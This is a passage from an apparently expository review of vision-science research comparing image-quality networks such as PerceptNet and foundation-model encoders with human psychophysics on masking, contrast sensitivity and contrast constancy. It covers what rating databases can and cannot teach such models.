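| Estimated human ceiling | | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

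The unconstrained network did best on photographs used in training but worse than the trained parametric one on new scenes. Its correlation dropped by 0.21 between training and test, against 0.13 for the trained parametric version and 0.12 for the hand-set one. The parametric versions also learned faster and more smoothly. Even the hand-set version did slightly better on KADID than SSIM (0.66) and LPIPS (0.70), a popular quality metric that puts trained weights on the layers of an object-recognition network.

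Several scores are above the human ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is roughly how well one typical observer agrees with the group average. Averaging removes most of the individual scatter, so a model can predict that average better than a single observer does.

If S is the spread of true quality across images and σ is the spread of individual opinions about one image, a single observer's correlation with the average is S/√(S² + σ²). A correlation of 0.86 implies σ²/S² ≈ 0.35. If 25 people rated each image, the noise variance in their average would be σ²/25, and a perfect model would reach a correlation of about 1/√(1 + 0.35/25) ≈ 0.99. A score of 0.90 on TID2013 therefore does not prove overfitting. The drop on KADID is better evidence, and so is the 0.96 on the training set, where the unconstrained network has about 4,500 weights per rating and can fit noise in the ratings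 as well as real differences in quality.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues interpret the ceiling differently. Only the hand-set version stays below it on all three databases, and not by much. They conclude that a network with human-like parameters can come close to human performance, and that the parameters may drift away from human values when the network is trained to perform better still. As they froze more of the hand-set layers, starting from the input, and trained the rest, the fit to the training ratings got worse.

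### Which formulas helped

To find out which formulas mattered, Vila-Tomás and colleagues trained 24 variants, each with a different combination of parametric and free layers. On the training database, every variant that beat the fully unconstrained network had Gabor filters in layer 6. The centre-surround formula in layer 4 seemed to lower performance.

| Formulas used | Variants | Average on TID2008 | Average on TID2013 |
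|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor only | 8 | 0.959 | 0.903 |
| Centre-surround only | 4 | 0.945 | 0.902 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Both | 8 | 0.933 | 0.891 |

Centre-surround filters did not lower the validation score on their own, and the variant that combined them with free cortical filters had the highest score, 0.908. The score dropped when formulas constrained both layers, and the researchers suspect that the two layers interact. Both formulas restrict which spatial frequencies pass through, so a free layer may compensate for the restrictions of the layer next to it, which a second restricted layer cannot do.

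All 24 variants scored between 0.887 and 0.908 on TID2013. A network with Gabor filters and the matching normalisation, which has 5,233 parameters, scored 0.906, and the one with 7.6 million scored 0.899. The choice of which layers to free barely changes the score, although the networks turned out to be very different inside.

### What the layers turned into

The researchers passed a photograph with a dark, unevenly lit area through each version and compared the responses layer by layer. They also plotted the filters and curves each layer had learned.

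Both parametric versions still compressed brightness. In the unconstrained network, layer 1 instead gave red, green and blue different curves, which changed the colours of the picture. Vila-Tomás and colleagues suspect that the photographs in the database lean towards a particular colour, and that the layer learned to correct for it.

The parametric network started with the correct red-green and yellow-blue channels, but training turned one of them into a second light-dark channel. The unconstrained network came closer to human vision here, as two of its three channels resembled the human ones. The parametric network had no advantage because layer 2 is the only layer its design leaves unrestricted. That layer's nine numbers can take any value in both networks, so training can move them away from human-like starting values.

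In the hand-set version, sensitivity to spatial frequency had the human band-pass shape, with moderate gain at 2 cycles per degree, the highest gain at 4, and declining gain above that. Layer 4 sharpened edges in both parametric versions, but in the unconstrained network its filters had no recognisable structure and the image began to lose its form. By layer 6, the unconstrained network's responses were repetitive, with no clear frequency or orientation, and its filters covered much less of the range of frequencies and orientations than the Gabor filters did.

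The parametric versions also still enhanced contrast. Layer 5 removed most of the uneven shading, and layer 7 restored details hidden by the shadow. But in the trained parametric version, the layer 7 formula changed so that, for some orientations, it weighed all other orientations equally. With such weights, stripes at right angles to the target would mask it as much as parallel ones, which does not happen in people.

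### Measuring the responses

Most of these judgements came from looking at filters and pictures. Vila-Tomás and colleagues did not measure thresholds in any of the three versions, so their results can show that a layer has an odd filter but not that the whole network misses a perceptual effect.

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026), from the same laboratory, comes closer to such a test. It covers ten properties of early human vision, from colour sensitivity to masking, and includes the original unconstrained PerceptNet. The researchers showed the networks calibrated patterns on plain and patterned backgrounds and measured visibility by the distance between responses.

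PerceptNet got some of the brightness and colour effects partly right, and its sensitivity to light-dark patterns peaked at medium frequencies, as human sensitivity does. Its sensitivity to coloured patterns also had a peak, whereas human sensitivity to colour is highest for coarse patterns and falls as they get finer. It also responded more strongly to yellow-blue patterns than to equivalent light-dark ones. Colour information was spread over all the filters of the last layer, which were all the same size.

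For a test pattern of 3 cycles per degree, a stronger mask of the same frequency and orientation made the test more visible to PerceptNet, the opposite of the human effect. For a pattern of 12 cycles per degree, the mask had no clear effect. Backgrounds with the same orientation as the test didn't reduce its visibility more than backgrounds with other orientations. PerceptNet has divisive normalisation in four of its layers, and its ratings correlate with human ones at 0.90 or better, yet it fails to show the masking effect that divisive normalisation is supposed to explain.

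The study gave each network an average score between −1 and 1 for agreement with human behaviour. PerceptNet scored 0.26, and BioMultiLayer, whose linear filters come from the vision literature, scored 0.68. Some of this advantage is guaranteed, because several of the tested properties, such as the shape of the filters, are built into BioMultiLayer. The researchers had also tuned its normalisation partly on psychophysical measurements, including masking, so it had better-chosen data as well as more structure. It still made errors in the interactions between different frequencies and orientations.

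A third network had the same early layers as PerceptNet but had learned to divide scenes into labelled regions, such as road and building. Its score of 0.20 was not significantly different from PerceptNet's, but it made different errors. Masks made a pattern of 3 cycles per degree less visible, as they do for people, but made a pattern of 12 cycles per degree more visible. Sensitivity to light-dark patterns kept rising with frequency instead of peaking. The same architecture can therefore acquire or lose an effect depending on the goal of training, and neither goal produced all the effects.

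### Feature spreading

Vila-Tomás and colleagues attribute the loss of interpretable layers to what they call feature spreading. Training spreads functions such as colour or texture analysis over several layers, so no layer keeps a recognisable role.

Two layers are enough to show how this happens. Suppose layer 4 multiplies fine detail by a, and layer 6 multiplies it by b. The output depends only on the product ab. A human-like network might have a = 0.5 and b = 1, so its early layer weakens fine detail. A network with a = 2 and b = 0.25 has exactly the same output, but its early layer strengthens fine detail. Ratings that depend on the output therefore give no reason to prefer one solution over the other.

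The normalisation between the two layers doesn't prevent the trade-off. If the input x to a normalisation layer grows by a factor c, and training raises the constant β by c², then

cx / √(c²β + Hc²x²) = x / √(β + Hx²)

so the change of scale disappears. Correlation leaves yet more freedom, because it ignores the overall size of the distances.

Colour can spread in the same way. Each filter in layer 6 sums over the three colour channels, so it can undo or complete whatever mixture layer 2 has produced. This seems to have happened in the trained parametric version, where layer 6 started with separate filters for each colour signal and ended up combining them after layer 2 had lost one of its opponent channels. Training also swapped the filters of the first and last channels in layer 4. The swap puzzled the researchers but made no practical difference, because both had become light-dark channels.

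An exact trade-off between parameters leaves the output unchanged and only makes the network harder to interpret. Other trade-offs are approximate. Moving a function from before a nonlinear step to after it can leave the responses to photographs in the database almost the same but greatly change the responses to other images, such as a striped patch on a striped background. This is how a network with functions in the wrong layers can rate photographs well and still get masking backwards.

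*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* explains the implausible filters of PerceptNet and the segmentation network in the same way: the goals were not demanding enough to force each function into its proper layer. The Gabor formula limits the spread by making layer 6 analyse frequency and orientation whatever the other layers do, but functions can still move between layers whose formulas allow them.

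### What the last 128 weights do

Spreading cannot occur below layer 8 in the hand-set version, because its early layers keep their human-like form and training can only turn each of the 128 cortical channels up or down. Training turned the colour channels down and the high-frequency channels up.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues attribute the result for the colour channels to the distortions in TID2008. In most of them, changes in light and dark matter more than changes in hue, so a model gains little from using colour and may do better without it. The researchers expect that a database made up mainly of colour distortions would have led to a different result.

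High frequencies probably gain weight for two reasons. First, noise and heavy compression alter fine detail, so channels tuned to it carry much of the information about how degraded an image is. Second, the early layers follow the contrast sensitivity function, which gives little weight to high frequencies. That function holds only for faint patterns, but the distortions that people rated were mostly easy to see. If the early layers pass a fine pattern at a quarter of the strength of a medium one, a final weight four times as large makes them equal. If this second reason is right, the boost is a crude form of contrast constancy. Unlike real constancy, a fixed weight also applies to faint patterns, so it would make the model too sensitive to fine detail near threshold.

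In the trained parametric version, many of the final weights went to zero and a few grew large. The researchers suggest that training selected the frequencies and orientations useful for predicting the ratings, and that the network might need fewer than they had provided. A model of human vision should keep the ones training dropped, because people can see those patterns even if they don't help in judging a compressed photograph.

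### A more demanding target

Vila-Tomás and colleagues also found evidence against the need for built-in structure. They trained an unconstrained network to copy all of the human-like model's final responses, without using human ratings. The network learned human-like filters, so its architecture could represent the human-like solution, and ordinary training could find it when the target was detailed enough.

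TID2008 has only 1,700 ratings, while copying the teacher's responses to a single image of 256 by 256 pixels means matching 524,288 numbers (128 channels at 64 by 64 positions). Many settings of the weights can fit the ratings, but far fewer will match every channel at every position. Copying can determine the shapes of the filters, but not every weight, because two neighbouring layers can be rescaled without changing the final responses.

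This makes the lack of constraints in the data a better explanation of the failures than any inability of free networks to represent human vision. It doesn't show that data alone would be enough in practice. Researchers built the teacher from formulas developed over decades of vision science, and its responses passed that structure on to the student. No experiment on people yields a complete list of responses for every image. The researchers also judged the recovered filters by inspecting them, so the simulation doesn't show whether the student's thresholds would match a person's.

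A training goal that needs neither a teacher nor human ratings would be more natural. In *From Images to Perception*, Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025) trained PerceptNet to reconstruct about 200,000 photographs. After its last layer they added a mirror-image network, which multiplies where PerceptNet divides, and they minimised the mean squared error between the reconstructed picture and the original. They then compared the distances between images in each layer with the human ratings in TID2013. The correlation was highest at PerceptNet's last layer, which represents the primary visual cortex.

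Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also trained versions to remove noise or blur, or to keep most responses small. Agreement with human ratings improved most when the noise was moderate, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and fell when it was stronger. Slight blur also improved agreement, but heavy blur reduced it. Encouraging small responses had less effect. The researchers suggest that the visual system may be tuned to remove the levels of noise and blur that improved agreement.

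That goes further than the evidence. Reconstruction gives the network a far richer target than a rating does, because the network has to account for every pixel, and it led to some agreement with people that the network wasn't trained to produce. But the researchers identified the best noise level by comparing each version with human ratings, and they did not test masking or examine the filters. The unconstrained PerceptNet also agreed well with human ratings, even though its layers lost their functions.

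## Why can a large set of rated photographs fail to teach a basic effect?

A model can miss a basic effect even when every layer follows a formula from vision science. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues fitted such a model to human ratings of distorted photographs. It predicted the ratings well but got cross-masking wrong, and they corrected the model using a few artificial patterns. They blame the database, arguing that cross-masking is so rare in it that a model can ignore the effect and still score well. Their experiment supports only part of this argument, because they never changed the data.

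### Model A

The fitted model, Model A, has four layers, each of which applies linear filters and then divisive normalisation. Layer 1 turns luminance into brightness, and layer 2 computes how much each point's brightness differs from that of its surroundings. Layer 3 weights spatial frequencies according to the human CSF and divides each response by the contrast energy nearby. Layer 4, which represents the primary visual cortex, uses a wavelet transform, a set of filters that each pick out one band (one range of frequencies at one orientation). Three frequency ranges and four orientations make twelve bands, and two more hold the finest and coarsest remaining detail.

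Layer 4 normalises each unit with the formula r = e/(b + Σ wⱼeⱼ), but the weight between two units is zero unless they belong to the same band. Nearby units tuned to fine horizontal stripes therefore weaken one another, while units tuned to coarse stripes have no effect on them. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues chose this simple scheme because it had been enough to match ratings well in their laboratory's earlier work.

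*Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* (2018), from the same laboratory, explains how the researchers set the parameters. For layers 2 and 3, they generated pairs of extreme distortions, much like eigen-distortions, from versions of the model with different parameters, and used the pairs to choose between the versions. They then fitted 45 parameters in layers 1 and 4 together to raise the correlation with the TID ratings. Most of these set the constant b and the size and strength of the neighbourhood in each of the 14 bands. Because the fitting took so much computation, they used only 48 rated images at a time and kept changing the sample. The correlation over the whole database reached 0.84, higher than SSIM's.

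### The artificial test

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tested Model A with two patterns, a coarse vertical one and a fine horizontal one. They raised the contrast of each pattern in steps on backgrounds of low or high frequency, with three orientations and four levels of contrast. They plotted only the responses of units tuned to the test pattern, rather than the summed change in all responses, because these units change most and largely determine the total.

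Model A got several things right. Its response grew with the pattern's contrast and levelled off at high contrast. It responded more to the coarse pattern than to the fine one, in line with the CSF. Stronger backgrounds weakened its response, and the masking of the coarse pattern followed the human trend.

Model A's error was in its response to the fine pattern. People see a fine pattern more easily on a coarse background than on a fine one, but both backgrounds weakened that response by the same amount.

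Layer 4 has no connection from coarse units to fine ones, so this suppression probably comes from layer 3, which divides by all nearby contrast, whatever its frequency. A fine background should mask the fine pattern further by exciting the fine units in layer 4, but this extra masking is negligible if the energies of those units are small compared with b.

A check with extreme distortions had not exposed the problem. In the 2018 study, the four-layer model's most visible distortions were coarse blotches in the smooth background of a portrait, and its least visible ones were fine noise in the face. The researchers took the clear visual difference between the two as a sign that the model worked. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues therefore warn that a model can produce convincing extreme distortions and still fail to reproduce related effects.

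### Model B

Model B keeps the first three layers and changes the normalisation in layer 4. Its weights also connect units in different bands and shrink as the bands grow further apart, over a range of about one octave (a doubling of frequency) and 30 degrees of orientation. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues took the remaining values from Model A. This "naive" version made the same mistake as Model A.

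They then tuned Model B by hand. They lowered b, especially for the fine bands, and strengthened the normalisation of fine units and weakened that of coarse units. They also added high-pass weights, which reduce the influence of coarse units on their neighbours and increase that of fine units.

A large b weakens the effect of a background on a unit's response. Suppose a fine pattern gives a unit an energy of 1, the unit's weight on itself is 1, and b = 10. The response is 1/(10 + 1) = 0.091. A fine background that adds 1 to the denominator lowers it by about 8%, to 1/12 = 0.083. With b = 1, the same background lowers the response by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33.

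Lowering b has a side effect. In the example, the response without a background rises from 0.091 to 0.5, which makes fine patterns far too visible compared with coarse ones. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues found that such changes quickly ruined the model's CSF-like behaviour and its agreement with the ratings. Model B avoids this by multiplying each unit's output by a constant:

K = κ (b + Σ wⱼeⱼ\*) / e\*

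Here e\* is the typical energy of natural images, and κ is the response the unit should give to it, which the researchers set to Model A's average response. An input at the typical level then always gives κ, whatever b and the weights are. In the example, e\* = 1 and κ = 0.091 give K = 0.18 when b = 1. The response is now 0.091 without the background and 0.061 with it, so the fine pattern alone is as visible as it was originally, and the background still masks it by cutting the response by a third.

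The constant makes tuning easier but adds no new abilities, because

K e / (b + Σ wⱼeⱼ) = e / (b/K + Σ (wⱼ/K) eⱼ)

so a model without K could give the same responses with other values of b and the weights.

After the tuning, a fine background masked the fine pattern more than a coarse background did, and the responses to the coarse pattern hardly changed. The naive and tuned versions of Model B agreed with the ratings about equally well, with no statistically significant difference.

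The naive version took its weights from a standard 1997 model of masking. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suggest these weights failed because different sets of filters spread an image's energy differently over the bands. If the filters put too much energy in the coarse bands, the normalisation weights have to compensate. The researchers advise checking that filters and weights from different models match before combining them.

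### Why the ratings left the error in place

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues, like Berardino, argue that the rated images cover only a small part of all possible images and reflect the interests of engineers. They add that engineers often set the strength of a distortion on a technical scale, such as the compression ratio, that has no fixed relation to how visible the distortion is.

Many of the rated images involve masking, but no systematic set of them varies the background's frequency independently of the distortion's. A model can therefore get cross-masking wrong with little or no drop in its correlation with the ratings.

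Natural scenes probably make this worse, because coarse and fine contrast tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a smooth region has a coarse energy of 1 and a fine energy of 0.2, and a busy region has 10 and 2. A model that computes masking as 0.1 times the coarse energy and a model that uses 0.5 times the fine energy both predict 0.1 for the smooth region and 1 for the busy one, so ratings of these regions can't separate the models. A purely coarse pattern with an energy of 10 would separate them, because the first model predicts masking of 1 and the second predicts none.

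The two versions of Model B are the best evidence for this explanation. They predict different cross-masking but fit the ratings equally well, so fitting the ratings does little to constrain the effect. However, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues did not count how often cross-masking occurs in the database. In a 2018 draft, they wrote that the effect was present but not in the right amount. In the published version, they say that no images show cross-masking between different frequencies on different backgrounds. Measuring the frequency content of each photograph and each distortion would settle the question.

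### A brightness curve that became a line

The formula in layer 1 can compress brightness as human vision does. But when the researchers fitted layers 1 and 4 together to the ratings, the constant in the formula's denominator unexpectedly became very large, which made the layer almost linear. The correlation with the ratings improved even so.

In any formula of the form x/(b + x), a constant b much larger than x makes the response nearly proportional to x. Doubling x from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the response by 1.33 when b = 0.5 and by 1.98 when b = 50.

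Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the photographs' low dynamic range, meaning a small ratio between their brightest and darkest parts. Over a small range of luminance, a straight line can approximate the human response curve well enough. They recommend fitting this layer on databases with a high dynamic range. The choice of distortions may similarly explain the suppressed colour channels in PerceptNet.

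The parametric network of Vila-Tomás and colleagues was also trained on TID2008 and still compressed brightness afterwards, so low dynamic range doesn't necessarily produce a linear result. Its parameters started at human-like values, and fitting the ratings may have required little change to them.

### Data, structure or an unfinished fit?

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tuned Model B by hand and never refitted it to the ratings, so we can't tell from their study how much of the failure came from the database and how much from Model A. Model A's structure contributed, because without connections between bands, layer 4 cannot produce the weak masking that people experience from a different frequency or orientation. The researchers accept that Model A was "somewhat rigid", but stress that the repair came mostly from the high-pass weights and needed no special weights for particular pairs of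 bands.

The naive Model B supports the researchers' view, since it had the new connections and still failed. The formulas also suggest that these connections were not the most important part of the repair. In layer 4 of Model A, coarse units already have no influence on fine ones, so Model B could not reduce it further. Its advantage over Model A must come largely from stronger masking among the fine units, which depends on b and on the weights within each band. The researchers had fitted both in Model A, so it could probably have shown at least part of the human pattern, but the fitting did not find values that produced it.

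The fit may be part of the cause. According to the 2018 study, samples of 48 images were too small to avoid overfitting unless the search ran longer. A larger sample might have led to different values of b, but it could not have added kinds of masking that the database lacks.

Fitting Model B to the ratings several times, each from a different starting point, would show whether this training ever produces human-like cross-masking. Vila-Tomás and colleagues ran a similar test. Their parametric network had weights between bands and started with human-like values, yet training on ratings still made some of its weights between orientations less human-like. Too few examples of cross-masking in the ratings would explain this result, but a lack of suitable structure would not.

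The training goal matters too. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues point out that other models have developed cross-masking from natural images when trained to transmit as much information as possible or to minimise errors. If so, natural photographs contain enough information to teach the effect, but fitting a model to ratings uses too little of it. They note that no one had systematically compared different goals on the same images.

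### Networks that learned masking from ratings

Ratings can teach a network about masking in general. In *Learning Local Distortion Visibility From Image Quality Data-sets* (2018), Kottayil, Valenzise and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how large an error must be before people see it in a given patch of a photograph, without giving it any measured thresholds. During training, they divided the average pixel error in the patch by the network's estimate and converted the result into a predicted rating. They assumed that every patch had the same quality rating as the whole photograph.

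They then tested it on thresholds Alam and colleagues measured in 2014 for a Gabor pattern on 1,080 patches of natural photographs. The table gives the typical error of several models in decibels, a logarithmic unit.

| Model | Source of its parameters | Error (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-control model | The 2014 thresholds | 5.19 |
| Neural network | The 2014 thresholds | 5.48 |
| Network of Kottayil and colleagues | TID2013 ratings | 5.63 |
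| Network of Kottayil and colleagues | CSIQ ratings | 5.69 |
| Network of Kottayil and colleagues | LIVE ratings | 5.99 |
| Older gain-control model by Teo and Heeger | Earlier threshold experiments | 6.86 |

The network trained on TID2013 did nearly as well as models fitted directly to the test data. None of the models is precise, because an error of 5.6 decibels corresponds to a factor of about 1.9 in contrast. Kottayil and colleagues also fitted a curve to convert their network's estimates to the measured scale, so the comparison tests the pattern of the thresholds, not their absolute size.

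The network's largest errors support the argument about rare examples. The LIVE database contains hardly any extremely dark or bright patches, and the network trained on it performed poorly on such patches. Leaving out 28 of the 1,080 patches raised the correlation between the network's predictions and the measured thresholds from 0.56 to 0.68.

This network can't show cross-masking because its estimate depends only on the photograph. It therefore predicts the same threshold for a fine distortion as for a coarse one.

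Çoğalan, Bemana and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking*, avoided this limitation by giving a three-layer network both the original and the distorted image. The network, trained only on KADID ratings, computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The researchers multiply both images by these weights and compare the results with an ordinary metric, such as the mean absolute error.

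The network learned to give less weight to noise in high-contrast regions and more weight to blur at high-contrast edges, as human observers do. It also did fairly well with two artificial patterns. A fine background masked a test pattern more as the background's contrast increased, and the weights for a chart of different frequencies roughly followed the upside-down U of the contrast sensitivity function (CSF). But the network suppressed coarse patterns too much. The masking test also used only a fine background, so it is unclear whether a coarse one would have masked the test pattern less.

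The variety of distortions mattered more than the number of photographs. With mean absolute error as the metric, the correlation with TID2013 ratings was 0.55 without the network. It rose to 0.67 after training on noise alone, 0.66 on blur alone, 0.73 on both, and 0.86 on all 25 distortion types. Cutting the number of original photographs from 81 to 40 made little difference.

Together, the results from the two networks suggest that a network can learn an effect from ratings when many of the rated images show it, as with the masking of noise by a busy background. By the same reasoning, Cai and colleagues suggest that networks detect faint patterns poorly because photographs rarely show such patterns on plain backgrounds.

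### The dispute over natural stimuli

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues took their title from an older debate about how to study nerve cells. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that researchers should build models of the visual cortex with artificial stimuli and use natural images only to test them. They listed five failures of the standard 1980s model, including that it lacked gain control and did not account for the influence of a cell's surroundings. Researchers had discovered all five with bars, gratings and similar patterns rather than natural images.

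One objection to studying visual cells with natural images is that the images' features are correlated. If a cell fires when a photograph contains an edge, it may be responding to the edge or to something that usually comes with edges. Separating the two requires assumptions about how the cell works, which is what the experiment is meant to reveal. The same problem arises when coarse and fine contrast rise together in rated photographs.

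Rust and Movshon also argued that the old model predicted responses to natural scenes poorly because it lacked mechanisms already known from artificial stimuli, such as gain control, so its failure revealed nothing new. Some researchers had instead taken the failure as evidence that simple stimuli miss important features of vision. Rust and Movshon did allow that natural images may be the best or only way to begin studying brain areas whose circuits are unknown.

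Felsen and Dan (2005) made the opposing case in the same issue of the journal, in *A natural approach to studying vision*. They note that most ideas about sensory processing come from simple stimuli, and that a growing number of researchers doubt that these are enough to explain the tasks animals perform in real life.

The dispute continued at the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. Movshon listed what synthetic stimuli had achieved and asked, "What more could a reasonable person want?" Johannes Burge answered that many models account very well for artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. His group had worked out the best possible rules for judging depth and speed from natural images, and these rules also predicted how people perform with classic artificial stimuli. Other speakers favoured computer-generated scenes,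 which can look realistic while the experimenter controls every part of them.

Model A complicates the division of labour that Rust and Movshon proposed. It passed a test on natural photographs but failed one on artificial patterns, so good predictions for natural images can't be the only measure of success. Burge complains of the reverse, that models fitted to artificial stimuli fail on natural ones.

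### Combining natural and artificial stimuli

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues propose keeping rating databases but alternating between training on ratings, to set the model's general behaviour, and training on artificial stimuli, to correct the details. The artificial stimuli could come from standard measurements, such as the data behind the international standards for colour vision and contrast sensitivity. The team did not try this, but it published the derivatives needed to fit Model B to measured thresholds automatically.

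They also recommend choosing a database to suit the effect. For masking, they prefer the 2014 thresholds of Alam and colleagues, who carefully controlled the contrast of the added patterns. But in the comparison by Kottayil and colleagues, training a network directly on those thresholds reduced the error only from 5.63 to 5.48 decibels. The thresholds may share the weakness of the ratings, because they were measured with Gabor patterns on natural patches, where coarse and fine contrast still vary together.

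Combining the two kinds of data is also technically difficult. Çoğalan and colleagues considered adding LocVis, a database that records how likely people are to notice a distortion at each point of an image. LocVis covers distortions near the threshold of visibility but is an unreliable measure of how strong clearly visible ones are, and ratings mostly concern those. They left merging the two to future work.

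Artificial patterns are also used as a final check on quality metrics. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) tested its metric for images and video on 14 sets of synthetic patterns with contrast, masking and flicker, because ordinary validation data might miss unusual cases. For clearly visible patterns in three colour directions, the metric matched human judgements of contrast. A rival metric, HDR-FLIP, overestimated the contrast of red-green and yellow-violet patterns.

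BioMultiLayer, whose name also appears on the published code for Models A and B, comes closest to testing mixed training. It was tuned partly on masking measurements, but it also has more built-in structure than PerceptNet, so the data alone may not explain why it agrees better with human behaviour.

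## Do networks trained on huge image collections acquire low-level human vision?

The rating databases hold about ten thousand distorted images at most, while many vision networks now learn from millions or billions of pictures. Human vision develops through long exposure to the world, so a network that has learned from enough pictures might acquire the same low-level effects without ratings. Cai and colleagues tested this on a wide range of networks. Some reproduced masking closely, but none followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. Other studies have reached more favourable conclusions about detection, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how researchers interpreted the networks' responses.

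### Nine tests for 43 encoders

An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Most of the encoders in the study came from foundation models, which are trained once on a very large collection and then used for many tasks. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn, without labels, to produce similar features for different views of the same picture. OpenCLIP learns to match pictures with captions, MAE to fill in missing parts of a picture, and SAM and SAM-2 to outline objects. SD-VAE compresses pictures for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers count 45 models, but two rows in their table of scores are for comparison only. One is ColorVideoVDP, a metric with human contrast sensitivity built in, and the other is a baseline that compares the pictures directly, without an encoder.

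Six of the nine tests measured detection on a uniform field. Four of these varied spatial frequency, one each for light-dark Gabor patches, light-dark noise, red-green Gabor patches, and yellow-violet Gabor patches. The other two varied a Gabor patch's luminance and its size, respectively. Two tests measured masking, one with a grating of the same frequency and phase as the target and one with random noise. The last test measured contrast constancy. The human reference was castleCSF for detection, thresholds from experiments published in 1992 and 1994 for masking, and Georgeson and Sullivan's matches for contrast constancy.

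If F is the list of features for the test picture and F′ the list for the reference picture, the difference between them is

S = (1/π) arccos( F·F′ / (||F|| ||F′||) )

S is the angle between the two lists, scaled so that 0 means the same direction and 1 means opposite directions. The researchers computed S for each combination of frequency and contrast and drew lines through the combinations with equal S. If an encoder detected patterns as people do, one of these lines would follow the human threshold curve.

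Cai and colleagues scored the encoders by the rank correlation between S and contrast near the human curve. They did not use the more obvious method of comparing the values of S along the curve, because some encoders gave S = 0 for most patterns near it, which means that their features did not register patterns people can just detect.

### Better at masking than at detection

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the versions of each encoder. A higher score is better, except in the last column, which gives the error in the matched contrasts.

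| Encoder | Versions | Detection (light-dark Gabor) | Masking by a matching grating | Masking by noise | Error in matched contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 9 | 0.34–0.57 | 0.35–0.54 | 0.48–0.89 | 0.32–0.68 |
| DINOv2 | 8 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.72–0.95 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.26–0.38 |
| OpenCLIP | 14 | 0.34–0.59 | 0.35–0.88 | 0.46–0.96 | 0.35–0.72 |
| SAM | 3 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.55–0.64 |
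| SAM-2 | 4 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.40–0.46 | 0.46–0.74 | 0.45–0.49 |
| MAE | 3 | 0.43–0.45 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.42–0.50 |
| SD-VAE | 2 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.42–0.67 |
| No encoder | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

No encoder followed the human detection curve. DINOv2 and SD-VAE were most sensitive to medium frequencies, as people are, but SD-VAE lost far more sensitivity to coarse patterns. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded erratically across frequencies. Responses to coloured patterns were even less regular and lacked the human shift in sensitivity towards coarse patterns. Only nine of the 43 encoders scored higher than the no-encoder baseline on light-dark Gabor patches.

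Most encoders detected larger patches more easily, as people do. This is little evidence of learning, though, because a larger patch changes more pixels, and the baseline scored 0.90 on this test.

Masking gave the clearest evidence of human-like behaviour. In DINOv2 and the best versions of OpenCLIP, the target contrast needed to reach a given S rose with mask contrast at roughly the human rate. All eight versions of DINOv2 beat the baseline by a clear margin on both masking tests, and all but one beat ColorVideoVDP on both. However, the masks were either gratings of the target's own frequency or noise containing many frequencies, so these tests would not reveal a cross-masking failure like Model A's.

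Cai and colleagues also report partial contrast constancy in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Both roughly followed the human matches, but showed more constancy than people at the highest frequencies and less below 1 cycle per degree. The baseline, a direct comparison of pixel values, weakens this result because only one encoder had a smaller error. Equal physical contrast changes pixel values by equal amounts at every frequency, so the baseline shows constancy automatically, even for faint patterns, where people don't.

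### Why masking but not faint patterns?

Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn masking more readily because photographs often contain patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain faint patterns on plain backgrounds. They did not count either kind of pattern or train an encoder on altered images to test this conjecture, and they acknowledge that their method can reveal correlations but not causes.

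The format of ordinary pictures makes the conjecture more plausible. In the middle of an 8-bit picture's range, neighbouring grey levels differ in luminance by about 1.7%, so a grating that alternates between them has a contrast of almost 0.9%. People can detect a contrast of about a third of 1% at the spatial frequency they see best. An encoder trained on such pictures has therefore had little chance to learn from patterns at the human threshold.

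An older experiment, reported by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, comes closer to a test. They lowered the contrast of photographs and measured how well networks named the objects in them. ResNet50 was right on 74% of the photographs at full contrast but only 7% at 5% contrast. They then trained it for five more rounds, setting the contrast of each training photograph at random between 1% and 100%. Its accuracy at 5% contrast rose to 71%, with no loss at full contrast, although the weights before and after this training had a correlation above 99.9%.

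Training three architectures from scratch under identical conditions showed that exposure to varied contrast mattered much more than architecture. Networks can learn to use faint patterns when their training images include them. But naming a faint object is a different task from detecting a faint grating. A network could learn to name faint objects by amplifying all faint input equally, which would not give it the human contrast sensitivity curve.

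The 45-model table includes two OpenCLIP copies of the same vision transformer, trained on different collections of captioned pictures. The one trained on OpenAI's collection scored 0.40 on masking by a matching grating, and the one trained on the public LAION-2B collection scored 0.88. Training can therefore determine whether an encoder shows masking, even when the architecture is the same. The comparison doesn't show which property of the pictures matters, since the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

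The scores seemed unrelated to an encoder's size or its performance on higher-level tasks. In the supplement, however, classification accuracy across DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP correlated with the masking and matching scores at 0.55 to 0.8 in absolute value, and less strongly with the detection scores. These correlations may reflect differences between the three families, since DINOv2 does well on both classification and the masking and matching tests. They don't show that human-like masking improves classification.

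### The same tests on quality metrics

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied similar detection, masking and matching tests to 34 image and video quality metrics, and added tests of flicker and of contrast across colours. The table shows nine of the metrics.

| Metric | How it works | Detection | Masking by a matching grating | Masking by noise | Error in matched contrast |
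|---|---|---|---|---|---|
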